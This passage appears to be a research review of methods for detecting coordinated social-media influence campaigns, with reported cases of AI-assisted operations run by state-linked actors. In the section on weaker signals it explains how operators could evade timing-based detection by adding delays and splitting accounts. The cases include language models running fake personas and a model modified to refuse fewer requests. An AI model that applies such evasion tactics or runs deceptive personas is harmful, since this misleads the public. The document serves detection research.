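| Co-link | 0.61 | 0.72 | 77 | 44 | 89 | 61 | 94 | 91 |
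| Co-repost | 0.55 | 0.69 | 58 | 94 | 76 | 62 | 59 | 85 |
| Hashtag sequence | 0.59 | 0.68 | 17 | 82 | 70 | 25 | 60 | 38 |
| Fast repost | 0.53 | 0.62 | 12 | 71 | 11 | 22 | 34 | 61 |
| Text similarity | 0.47 | 0.52 | 32 | 73 | 81 | 64 | 90 | 77 |
| All five combined | | | 84 | 97 | 96 | 87 | 97 | 96 |

Shared links captured the most accounts in China, Egypt–UAE, Russia and Venezuela, but fewer than half in Cuba, where shared reposts captured 94 per cent. In Iran, shared text, reposts and links captured nearly the same number of accounts. None of the traces did much better than guessing with the earlier settings, which researchers had made strict to avoid accusing innocent users.

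A method can capture most campaign accounts and still fail to distinguish them from control accounts. Text similarity captured 90 per cent of the Russian accounts, but its average AUC was 0.52, presumably because it connected a similar share of control accounts.

The paper's main proposal is to stop looking for pairs of near-identical accounts and look instead for accounts that resemble many others. It ranks accounts by eigenvector centrality, in which an account's score depends on the scores of the accounts connected to it:

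x(u) = (1/λ) × Σ x(v), summed over every account v connected to u

The constant λ, the network's largest eigenvalue, keeps the scores consistent with one another. Under this measure, an account that weakly resembles 200 well-connected accounts outranks one that exactly copies only one other account. Dropping low-scoring accounts instead of weak connections raised precision by 0.42 on average, with about the same recall. When the researchers merged all five networks, connecting two accounts if any trace connected them, centrality reached an average AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76. A classifier trained on each account's position in the merged network did better, with an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96.

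The paper argues that merging helps because different accounts in a campaign use different tactics, and that the groups found by different traces hardly overlap. The percentages contradict the second claim, at least for Cuba, where one trace captured 94 per cent of the accounts and another 82 per cent, so at least 76 per cent must appear in both. Merging added only three percentage points to the best single trace in Cuba and Russia, compared with 23 in Iran. The practical benefit of merging is that an analyst need not know in advance which trace a new campaign will leave.

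The high centrality scores may also be partly due to the difference in record length between campaign and control accounts. The 33 Venezuelan campaign accounts have about 290,000 posts each, while their controls have about 180. An account with that many posts has far more chances to have an item in common with another account. Cosine similarity corrects for volume, but the best version of the merged network ignored how strong each connection was, so its scores probably partly reflected how many posts the researchers had for each account.

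*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) matched each campaign account with an ordinary user from the target country who posted about as often. In a stricter test, the ordinary users had also used the campaign's hashtags in the same period. The study linked two accounts if they posted identical text within a minute of each other, or if they reposted the same post within a minute of each other at least ten times. For the Internet Research Agency's American accounts, this method flagged more than 80 per cent of the campaign accounts and about 1 per cent of the ordinary users. Across the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 posts, it flagged 74 per cent of campaign accounts on average, but only a few of those campaigns had comparison groups.

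Twitter might have found the accounts by looking for the same patterns, which would make the test circular. Schoch and colleagues reply that the method also worked on the South Korean intelligence service's accounts, which Twitter had not identified. They add that Iranian accounts that had posted identical text appeared in separate Twitter releases, months apart, which suggests that Twitter was not searching for copied text at the time.

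Copied text was the most trustworthy evidence in Schoch and colleagues' study and nearly worthless in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, which defined it differently. Schoch and colleagues required the same words in the same minute, while *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* accepted posts with a similar meaning up to a year apart. People who discuss the same election will write many such posts. Loosening the definition therefore doesn't solve the problem of language models rewording posts, because it also connects ordinary users.

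### Fans, activists and breaking news

TF-IDF removes many of the false alarms that big news causes, since an item that everybody shares has almost no weight, but it adds false alarms for small communities. In the dam example, A and B might be sockpuppets or residents whose houses the reservoir would flood. Residents would use the same rare hashtags, share the same local newspaper article and repost the same neighbour, and TF-IDF would give each item a high weight.

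Openly organised groups produce even stronger patterns. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* describes how teenagers on TikTok organised in June 2020 to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and leave them empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them under its rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because they had not used fake accounts or misled Facebook's users. The survey also mentions sports fans, who support their team in unison without agreeing on a plan.

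Software can make strangers look coordinated too. Pacheco and colleagues point out that when a news site's share button fills in the text of a post, everyone who clicks it publishes the same sentence. A post that spreads quickly also collects many reposts within the same minute. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires* notes that tight clusters of accounts reposting the same things together can indicate either automation or popularity. Such clusters were expected among the users who blamed the fires on arson, since earlier reports had suggested that many were bots, but the study did not find them.

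Twitter's own decisions show how hard it is to distinguish coordinated manipulation from genuine organized posting. The Cuban accounts it removed in 2020 included the group DeZurdaTeam, which announced a hashtag every week and invited users to post about it. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Cuba, the Internet Research Agency* found that Twitter later restored several of the group's main accounts, and that hundreds of other accounts named the group in their profiles.

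Schoch and colleagues tested one grassroots campaign, in which German influencers and ordinary users encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The participants copied text and made simultaneous reposts about as rarely as random users did. This result is encouraging, but the participants were writing personal messages. The same test would wrongly flag a genuine movement that gives its supporters a text to paste.

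### Reposting rings and copied text in the Israel–Hamas war

Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, applied the method of Pacheco and colleagues to 4.57 million posts by 1.5 million accounts. Nearly all the posts date from 7 October to 15 December 2023, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT. The team compared accounts by the users they reposted and by their hashtags, links, images and words, and kept only the most similar 0.001% of account pairs. After they dropped groups of fewer than six accounts, 11 groups remained, with 541 accounts in total.

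Every surviving connection came from reposts or shared wording. Eight groups reposted the same few users, and three pasted the same text. In eight of the 11 groups, reposts made up at least 95 per cent of activity. If any operators behind these accounts had access to a language model, they were relying on tactics from ten years earlier.

The largest group mainly reposted two accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Another had only eight members but supplied 29 per cent of the reposts of an Indian fact-checking organisation. Half of this group's most-shared material was a false claim that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies in Gaza. The video came from a 2013 student protest in Egypt.

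Other groups seem to have been advocates. One pasted a call for a ceasefire from a Quaker lobbying organisation's official online campaign. The accounts in this group wrote almost nothing else and reposted heavily, so Elmas and colleagues suspect they were a network of repost bots. But supporters who rarely write their own posts and used a ready-made text would look much the same. Another group asked for Starlink internet access for Gaza, and a third reposted content from the Ahmadiyya Muslim community's press office and publications.

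Elmas and colleagues consider four of the groups consistent with open organising and four others suggestive of inauthentic activity, but they had no account-level evidence to confirm either judgement. Of the 191 posts that at least five members of a group had reposted, 12 were misleading, and three groups shared all 12. Toxic language did not help to identify these groups. The group that spread the Al Jazeera claim was less toxic than ordinary users, and the most toxic group had shared none of the misleading posts.

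The study is weaker evidence about hashtags and links. Only 227 accounts had shared enough links to compare, so a link-sharing campaign would have been hard to find. The strict cut-off also biases the results towards crude campaigns. The study compared the words in posts and kept only the closest matches, so it would probably have missed a group whose posts a language model had reworded. It therefore shows that copying continued after language models became available, but not how many campaigns had stopped copying. This problem does not affect the reposting groups, because a repost needs no rewording.

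## Telling coordination from coincidence

Most methods that look for synchrony or shared items sort accounts into groups, and they find groups in almost any data. A group is evidence of coordination only if its members act more alike than independent accounts would. Researchers therefore need a null model, a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they were not coordinating. They can instead use control accounts, as Pantè and colleagues did to test the supposed cooperation between states, but an analyst studying a new campaign rarely has a good set.

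### Why random data contain groups

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, examines networks in which nodes are connected at random. One example has 200 nodes and a 2 per cent chance of a connection between any two, which gives about 400 connections. If the nodes are divided at random into seven equal groups, each group contains about eight connections, and the groups together contain 14 per cent of the total. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some put far more connections inside the groups by chance. A search typically finds a division with about 36 connections inside each group, which together make up nearly two-thirds of the total.

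Many grouping algorithms search for the division with the highest modularity. This score compares the connections inside the groups with the number expected by chance, so the search compares the best of a huge number of divisions with an average one. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* points out that the method always finds high-scoring groups in networks generated by its own null model. *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* extends the point to all clustering procedures. Iannucci and colleagues (2025) chose the decay rate that gave the highest modularity, so a high score was not evidence that their data contained a campaign.

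A significance test on the whole network does not solve the problem. *Significant community structure via statistical tests?* gives the example of a random network with one tightly connected group added. The network's modularity is high enough to pass the test, but of the eight groups found, only one roughly matches the added group, and the other seven are meaningless.

### How much sharing is coincidence

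One kind of null model estimates how many items two accounts would share by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) lists each use of a hashtag as a row with an account and a hashtag, then shuffles the hashtags across rows. This randomizes who used which hashtag but preserves each account's number of uses and each hashtag's popularity. The paper approximates the shuffle with 100,000 random draws for each pair of activity levels. A pair of accounts' p-value is the share of draws that give a similarity at least as high as the real one.

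Many studies use a fixed similarity cut-off, which tends to connect accounts simply because they post a lot. The typical cosine similarity by chance rises from about 0.2 for two accounts with ten hashtag uses each to above 0.9 for two accounts with 500. In the Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, meaning that chance would usually have made the more active pair even more similar.

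Silva and colleagues ranked accounts by multiplying the p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiplying the results across all of an account's partners. The average AUC over nine campaigns was about 0.75. It was 1.00 for a Venezuelan campaign and 0.97 for the Cuban one, but 0.34 for one of the Iranian campaigns, where the control accounts looked more coordinated than the campaign accounts. The ranking covers only accounts with enough activity to compare, which for the UAE campaign included 2,822 of 3,658 campaign accounts but only 450 of 10,545 controls.

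The shuffle ignores topics and communities, so neighbours who oppose the same dam would still look suspicious. It also ignores time.

### Testing the timing of one pair

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tests whether two accounts that acted on the same items did so closer together in time than chance would explain. All three researchers had earlier developed the 2025 decay method with a fourth colleague.

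Suppose accounts A and B both used three hashtags. For the first hashtag, the method collects the gaps between the two accounts' uses, as the decay method did, and averages them. It then makes 100 randomised copies of the data in which both accounts use the hashtag as often as before, but at new times. If two of the copies have an average gap as short as the real one, the p-value is:

p = (2 + 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.030

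Adding 1 to both numbers prevents a p-value of zero. If nine copies match the real gap for the second hashtag and 19 for the third, their p-values are 0.099 and 0.198. Fisher's method combines the three:

−2 × (ln 0.030 + ln 0.099 + ln 0.198) = 14.9

For independent accounts, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, two for each hashtag. It would reach 14.9 only 2.1 per cent of the time, so the pair's combined p-value is 0.021. The last step turns this into a score:

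score = −ln p − 1 = −ln 0.021 − 1 = 2.86

If the null model is right, the scores of independent pairs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Pairs that share no items score 0.

### Four definitions of chance

The result depends on how the method draws the new times. Iannucci and colleagues compare four null models.

| Null model | New time for each action | What it treats as coincidence |
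|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Any time between the first and last action of that type in the data | Only being in the same dataset |
| Uniform-account | Any time in the account's own active period | Being active in the same months or years |
| Account-activity | The same date, at an hour typical of that account on that weekday | Also posting on the same days and at the same hours |
| Item-virality | A time when some account in the data acted on the same item | Reacting to an item when everyone else does |

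Two strangers who both post about football in their lunch break may post at similar times. The two uniform models treat this as suspicious, but the account-activity model does not, because it accounts for when each person usually posts. If a goal leads both of them to use the same hashtag within a minute, the account-activity model also treats that as suspicious, because it doesn't account for news. The item-virality model accounts for the goal's effect on the hashtag but not for the strangers' posting habits, so none of the four models accounts for both.

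A stricter null model is not always better. A troll farm's staff work the same hours, so a model that treats shared hours as coincidence discards some of the evidence against them.

### How strong a signal has to be

The scores for each pair of n accounts form a square table, with a row and a column for each account. If k of the accounts coordinate, the scores where their rows and columns meet are higher than elsewhere. Iannucci and colleagues adapt statisticians' results on when it is possible to detect such a hidden block.

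The signal strength μ is the average score of the pairs inside the group. In the model, about 8 per cent of the group's pairs have a p-value below 0.05 when μ is 0.2, and 22 per cent do when μ is 1, compared with 5 per cent of independent pairs.

No test is reliable when

μ < the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 × n / k²

No test is reliable below this threshold, in the sense that its chance of a false alarm and its chance of missing a real group add up to at least 0.34, compared with 1 for a coin toss.

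Fast tests, whose running time stays manageable as the number of accounts grows, work when

μ ≥ the smaller of √n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

The first formula is for the spectral test, which looks for an unusually large eigenvalue in the table of scores. The second is for the sum test, which adds up all the scores.

With 100 campaign accounts among 10,000, the two expressions for the lower threshold give 0.31 and 1.41. The smaller value applies, so no test is reliable when the signal is below about 0.31. Nobody has proved whether any test works between 0.31 and 0.43. Above 0.43, an exhaustive search through every group of 100 accounts would succeed, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ such groups. Of the two fast tests, the spectral test needs a signal of 1.01 and the sum test needs 1.43, so both fail below about 1.01.

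Iannucci and colleagues call detection impossible below the lower threshold, hard between the two, and easy above the upper one. A larger group is much easier to detect:

| Campaign accounts among 10,000 | No reliable test below | Fast tests work from |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

At a signal of 0.2, no test is reliable for a group of fewer than about 198 accounts, and fast tests need about 267. The figure of 267 comes from the sum test, which adds up the scores of all pairs of accounts. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, and the sum of their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 7,070. At this signal, a group of 100 has 4,950 pairs and adds only 990 to the sum, too little to distinguish from chance variation. A group of 267 has 35,511 pairs and adds about 7,100, or one standard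 deviation.

A rise of one standard deviation is still weak evidence, so the formula gives only the point where the sum test begins to be useful. To raise the sum by three standard deviations, the group would need about 460 accounts. The sum test can also show only that a group exists, not which accounts belong to it. The spectral method can identify the accounts, but at a signal of 0.2 it needs a group of 501.

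### What the thresholds assume

The formulas assume that all pairs of accounts are independent, although pairs with an account in common are not. They also assume that there is a single group of known size, that every pair in it coordinates equally strongly, and that every pair in the data shares at least one item. In real data most pairs share nothing, which reduces the noise, so some campaigns that are hard or impossible to detect under the formulas may be detectable in practice. The claim that no other fast test could do better depends on the planted clique hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to find a small, fully connected group in a random network. Even if the hypothesis is true, the claim applies only to groups of at least about √n accounts, or 100 in this example.

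The hardest assumption to meet is that the null model is correct. In the median real campaign, control pairs had an average score of 0.005 under the account-activity model, instead of the expected 0. Across 50 million pairs, that error adds about 250,000 to the sum, or 35 standard deviations, so the sum test would produce a false positive for 10,000 ordinary people. The calculation with 267 accounts would hold in practice only if the null model were accurate to about 0.0001 per pair. The spectral test is less sensitive, since a uniform error starts to matter only at about 0.01 per pair in a population of this size.

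### Results on 26 campaigns

Iannucci and colleagues applied the test to the 26 campaigns with control accounts from Seckin and colleagues. They looked at seven types of action: using a hashtag, sharing a link, mentioning an account, replying to a post or to an account, and reposting a post or an account. The study has 199 cases. Each is a campaign with one type of action or, it seems, with all the types pooled, since 26 campaigns and seven types would give only 182. They used the labels to measure each campaign's signal and then checked which threshold it passed.

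The table also gives the median F1 score of the spectral method in the easy cases, measured against all the accounts in the campaign.

| Null model | Easy | Hard | Impossible | No signal | Median F1, easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 168 (84%) | 25 | 6 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Uniform-account | 162 (81%) | 26 | 10 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Account-activity | 107 (54%) | 24 | 51 | 17 | 0.46 |
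| Item-virality | 72 (36%) | 13 | 14 | 100 | 0.39 |

The thresholds predict whether detection succeeds. In the hard and impossible cases, the median F1 was never above 0.04. But an analyst cannot apply the thresholds to a new campaign, because measuring its signal requires knowing which accounts belong to it.

Signal strength also depends on the definition of chance. For reposts of the same post, the same campaigns had an average signal of 3.43 under the uniform-account model, 1.61 under the account-activity model and −0.15 under the item-virality model. The last figure is partly an artefact of the data, which contain so few control accounts for each item that many posts and links have exactly two users. For these items, the item-virality model can only swap the two times or make them equal. Neither gives a longer gap than the real one, so the p-value is always 1, even if the accounts acted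 in the same second. On a live platform, where a post may have thousands of reposts, this model might find more coordination than the 36 per cent suggests.

The two uniform models have the opposite fault. They gave control pairs a positive average score in almost every case, so they classify ordinary people as coordinated too.

The spectral method's best median F1 was 0.62, for reposts of the same post under the uniform-account model, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 20 methods in the 2025 comparison. Both figures benefit from the labels, because the spectral method is given the number of campaign accounts to look for, and the older score uses whichever group best matches the campaign. The improvement is also limited to certain types of action. Over all seven types, the spectral method's median under the same model was 0.40, barely above the older 0.39. It beat all 20 older methods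 in 10 of the 28 combinations of action type and null model.

### Dense groups that are not the campaign

An analyst without labels might look for the group of accounts with the highest scores and test whether it is denser than expected by chance. Iannucci and colleagues tried this with a search that starts with all the accounts and removes them one at a time, keeping the densest group found along the way. They then shuffled the scores among the pairs of accounts 100 times and repeated the search. Depending on the null model, the real group was significantly denser than the shuffled ones in 181 to 192 of the 199 cases. But it contained more campaign accounts than a random selection in only 84 to 143 cases.

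All six cases that the uniform-modality model classed as impossible contained a significantly dense group, but none of these groups matched the campaign better than chance. When the researchers pooled all types of action, the accounts the spectral method chose had an average score 1.5 to 3.8 times that of the real campaign. Median precision was between 0.04 and 0.22, so 78 to 96 of every 100 flagged accounts would be controls.

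Some control accounts may belong to unlabelled spam networks, and others may be fans or activists. Shuffling the scores breaks up every real community, innocent or not, so the test can only show that the data are not random.

A campaign can also be detectable without forming a dense network. With one-minute windows, Panayiotou and colleagues found that the largest group in the Egypt–UAE campaign consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts for most of the period. Yet pairs of accounts in the group rarely shared more than one repost within a window. Ranking groups by density would have put this group below a group of fans who repost everything from the same singer.

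### Why combining types of action helps less than expected

In theory, combining evidence from several types of action makes weak campaigns detectable. If a group coordinates equally strongly in M types of action, adding the scores multiplies the signal by M but the noise only by √M, so all the thresholds fall by a factor of √M. With seven types, the 100 accounts in the example would need a signal of 0.38 instead of 1.01.

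Adding the scores for the seven types requires every pair of accounts to share items of all seven. In the median campaign, pairs that shared anything shared an average of only 1.34 types. Accounts in the same campaign also behaved differently. If half coordinate through hashtags and half through reposts, adding the scores mostly mixes each half's signal with the other half's noise.

Pooling the types of action put 18 to 23 of the 26 campaigns in the easy class, depending on the null model, and the four null models agreed more often. But every campaign that was easy after pooling was already easy for at least one type of action alone, and pooling made the members harder to find. A search given the group's size had a median F1 of 0.02 to 0.19 on the pooled data, compared with 0.37 to 0.69 in the easy cases with one type. Part of the drop is because the pooled data contain more accounts and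 the search has to find nearly the whole campaign. Still, an analyst who does not know which type of action a campaign relies on may do better to test each type separately and correct for the extra tests.

### Campaigns that did not hide

The uniform null models, which are the crudest, separated campaign accounts from controls more clearly than the realistic models did. They did so even though they ignore daily routines and breaking news, and wrongly treat ordinary users as synchronised. Iannucci and colleagues see this as a warning about the data, because a model that ignores ordinary timing patterns could not have separated the groups so well if the campaign accounts had followed those patterns. They conclude that these accounts were not using ordinary timing patterns to hide, and they offer two explanations.

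The platform may have caught the careless operators and missed those who blended in better. No null model can correct for this, because there is no labelled data for the accounts it missed.

Campaign accounts also have much longer records than the controls, which makes the same behaviour look far more coordinated. Suppose two accounts repost the same post an hour apart. If both are campaign accounts with five-year records, the uniform-account model spreads their actions over five years, and almost none of the 100 randomised copies will put the reposts within an hour of each other. The p-value is 1/101, and the score is 3.62. If both are controls with posts from a single day, about eight copies will put the reposts that close together, which gives a p-value of 0.09 and a score of 1.4.

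The account-activity model gives some idea of how much this matters, because it keeps every action on its original date and so depends much less on the length of the record. Across all single types of action, the median F1 was 0.40 under the uniform-account model and 0.24 under the account-activity model. Some of the drop may have occurred because the stricter model discarded real evidence, such as accounts becoming active on the same days, but part of the higher score probably comes from how researchers collected the controls. The two models performed almost equally well in the easy cases, so detecting the strongest campaigns does not depend on the artefact.

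### What a weaker signal would mean

The F1 of 0.62 therefore applies to campaigns that a platform caught and whose operators made little effort to vary their timing. An operator can weaken the signal by adding random delays, matching the pace at which ordinary users start sharing an item, or having accounts share fewer items. If the signal fell from 1.1 to 0.2, a campaign of 100 accounts among 10,000 would go from just detectable to undetectable by any test of this kind.

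An operator can also make accounts harder to detect by dividing them into separate groups. At a signal of 0.2, a single group of 1,000 accounts among 10,000 raises the sum of scores by 14 standard deviations. If the operator splits it into ten groups that never act on the same items, the sum rises by only 1.4 standard deviations.

Investigators can detect weaker coordination by searching fewer accounts. Among a million accounts, fast tests need a signal of about 10 to find a group of 100. At a signal of 0.2, the same group reaches the sum test's threshold only if the analyst can narrow the search to about 1,400 accounts without losing any members. Creation dates or shared websites might help narrow it that far. Waiting also helps if the accounts keep acting on the same items, because Fisher's method adds up the small amount of evidence from each item.

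These limits apply only to evidence from the timing of shared actions, and not to the login records that only platforms have.

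## AI-driven influence accounts found in practice

Twitter's last release came out just before ChatGPT did, so the evidence on AI-assisted campaigns comes from threat reports by AI companies and platforms, court papers, leaked documents and outside researchers. In some operations, a language model drafts text or images, and people decide what to post and when. In others, software runs the accounts, and the model writes their posts or chooses which posts they like and whom they answer. Drafting changes a campaign's wording, but people still control its schedule, accounts and hashtags. These can also change when software runs the accounts.

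### Models as drafting tools

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* announced that the company had closed ChatGPT accounts linked to covert operations. OpenAI found that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. One operator, the Israeli company Stoic, used AI to invent personas and to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, according to KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Every operation in OpenAI's report mixed AI-written and human-written material. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said that models raised output and improved translation but did not solve the main problem of getting posts in front of people credibly.

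A year later, OpenAI caught Chinese operators using ChatGPT to write posts, comments, and performance reviews describing this work to their bosses, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Twitter's archive has the accounts' posts but no such reviews, and it doesn't include the orders operators received, which Keller and colleagues could learn only from a court case. But operators who write their own reviews have a reason to exaggerate, so their claims about reach need checking against the posts.

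In October 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. It judged that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor. The accounts were created in 2023, but almost all their posts date from January 2025 onward. Some of their images and videos were AI-generated, including a fake clip of an air strike on Tehran's Evin prison. The clip appeared on 23 June 2025, while the real bombing was reportedly still under way, and the Citizen Lab took this as a sign of advance planning. Such timing is weaker evidence than it used to be, because anyone with a video generator can now produce a clip within minutes of the first news.

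OpenAI's next major Chinese case, in February 2026, involved one person associated with Chinese law enforcement who described "cyber special operations" to ChatGPT. Investigators searched online for the results. The American television station KQ2 reported that the user mentioned faking a dissident's death with an obituary and photos of a gravestone, and that false rumours of that death had circulated in 2023. The user also asked for a plan to discredit Japan's incoming prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, partly by stirring up anger about US tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but in late October 2025 hashtags attacking Takaichi and complaining about the tariffs appeared on a forum for Japanese graphic artists.

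If the same operation was behind those hashtags, people or another model must have done the work that ChatGPT refused to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages. One company's record of prompts can therefore show what a campaign intended but omit much of what it published.

### The data centre campaign and X's takedown

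OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. In one, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators prompted ChatGPT in simplified Chinese for short English comments that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Accounts on X that were probably fake and posed as Americans posted the comments and matching cartoons, along with links to real news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction, which refers to the auctions in which a grid operator secures future power supplies.

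The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. This makes it harder to distinguish using a model to draft posts from using it to run accounts, because a script the model wrote once may determine when every post appears, even though the model chooses none of them.

The operators used ChatGPT to edit work reports, which show that they knew how platforms find networks. They planned backup accounts and wanted to keep each account's activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. They also planned to have the accounts interact to amplify their messages, which would create the connections they were trying to hide.

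OpenAI's other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", wrote comments and cartoons about American trade and technology policy. Through the cluster's X accounts, OpenAI found another group of accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. This group did not appear to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so a search of prompts would not have found it. OpenAI used older kinds of evidence to connect the two groups. Accounts from both had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it had opened in late 2025 and had few or no followers and few posts, and X had apparently suspended them all independently. The timing alone is weak evidence, since ordinary readers often share a post on the same day, but OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the post and found none that looked genuine.

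OpenAI was more cautious about linking "Tech and Tariffs" to *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025), a Chinese-origin network that had used ChatGPT to write posts about the South China Sea. One "Tech and Tariffs" account had shared the same images of the Philippine president as that network, but OpenAI considered this insufficient to connect the two operations.

On 27 August 2026 X announced it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. It published screenshots but named no accounts. Darren Linvill of Clemson University noticed #capacityauction in the screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson database that keeps posts from suspended accounts. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts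 that had received no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

The hashtag, subject and AI-made cartoons match those in OpenAI's June report, so X and OpenAI were probably describing parts of the same operation. X could count the accounts, while the prompts OpenAI saw suggested that a contractor with government clients was involved. DiResta points out that login data do not always reveal this.

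Linvill's check covers only accounts that used one hashtag, so it may have missed some of the 200, and it gives no information about the other 199,800. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* estimates that only 5,000 to 11,000 Chinese inauthentic accounts were active on X from 2024 to 2026. Both figures could be right if most of the bot farm was idle, or if Two Six missed much of it. Researchers could find out which explanation is correct if they had an archive.

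Most of the archive methods would work poorly on these accounts, because two or three posts are too few to reveal a daily schedule and many studies drop accounts with so few posts before comparing them. The hashtag is more useful because ordinary people rarely write about capacity auctions. Dozens of new accounts using the same obscure tag within a few days would stand out even if a model had worded every post differently.

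### False experts and unwitting staff

On 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. SC Media UK's *OpenAI disrupts Russian-linked AI influence campaign targeting Western audiences* reports that the operators told ChatGPT to avoid linguistic clues to their origin. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that gave Russia the highest military score.

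OpenAI shared what it knew with Meta, which then found the operation's accounts on its own platforms. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. Some belonged to invented analysts and journalists with AI-made portraits and videos. About 200 accounts followed the Pages and about 200 followed the Instagram profiles. An outsider looking for synchronised posts would have been unlikely to find such a small group among thousands of ordinary users, unless it was very strongly coordinated.

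OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* added two more cases on 8 October. In "Dark Clark", a Russian group controlled a Latin American research platform through a fake persona, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and less often for campaign content, which included fake leaked documents. But Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that local employees wrote much of the platform's published research, apparently in good faith and without knowing that they worked for Russians.

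A detector of machine-written text would have correctly classified most of that research as human-written. The deception was about who was paying for it. OpenAI rates how far operations spread on a scale whose lowest level, Category One, means activity on a single platform with no sign of a wider audience. It put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One and "Dark Clark" in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. "Dark Clark" therefore spread much further, although it apparently relied less on AI for its public material. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they show that the amount of AI-written text is a poor guide to a campaign's reach.

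The other October case, "Bogus Bylines", was Iranian. Its operators placed almost 100 articles in the press under the names of fake journalists and also posted comments in bulk. An archive of removed accounts would contain the comments but not the articles.

Propagandists have used other companies' models in similar ways. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used it to produce articles.

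### Accounts that software runs

In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that posted text written by a language model. ChatGPT often used the phrase "as an AI language model" when it declined a request, so they searched Twitter for posts containing it. Most of the accounts they found seemed to belong to people quoting the chatbot, but one group promoted the same three websites, including fox8.news, and posted largely about cryptocurrency. The accounts in this group followed, replied to and reposted one another, forming a dense cluster. Their operator had evidently let software publish the model's answers unread, since a person would have deleted the refusals. Nobody linked fox8 to a state.

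In July 2024 the US government disrupted a Russian network on X. The Russian security service FSB operated it with software developed by the state broadcaster RT, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024). The department searched 968 accounts, and X suspended the rest of those named in the court documents. The operators used AI to create fictitious profiles, many of them supposed Americans, and promoted Russian positions through them. According to a technical advisory by the FBI and its partners, the software, Meliorator, stored each persona as a "soul" and its automated actions, such as liking or reposting, as "thoughts". The actions were therefore more like an ordinary bot's than like choices made by a language model.

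The department also seized two internet domains that the operators had used for the accounts' email addresses. An analyst with only the public posts could not have seen those addresses and would have had to rely on repeated messages and shared reposts.

Later in 2024, Clemson researchers found a different pattern in a network of at least 686 X accounts, which used a model to write replies to other users' posts. The accounts had posted more than 130,000 times that year, mostly in support of Republican candidates in the US elections. The researchers could not establish who ran them. The operators apparently began with OpenAI's models and later switched to a version of Meta's Llama 3 modified to refuse fewer requests. The average of about 190 posts per account is unremarkable. Replies also make a network harder to detect, because two accounts can support the same candidate all year without sharing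 a hashtag, link or repost. Accounts that keep replying to the same people do still leave a trace.

In April 2025 Anthropic reported a commercial service that gave the model more control. The service ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for at least four campaigns with different political aims. Claude wrote comments and decided whether an account should like, share, answer or ignore a post, based on its persona's political views. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but no post went viral. Anthropic suspected that states were among the clients but could not confirm it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connects the service to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had exposed earlier, so the same actor had used at least two companies' models.

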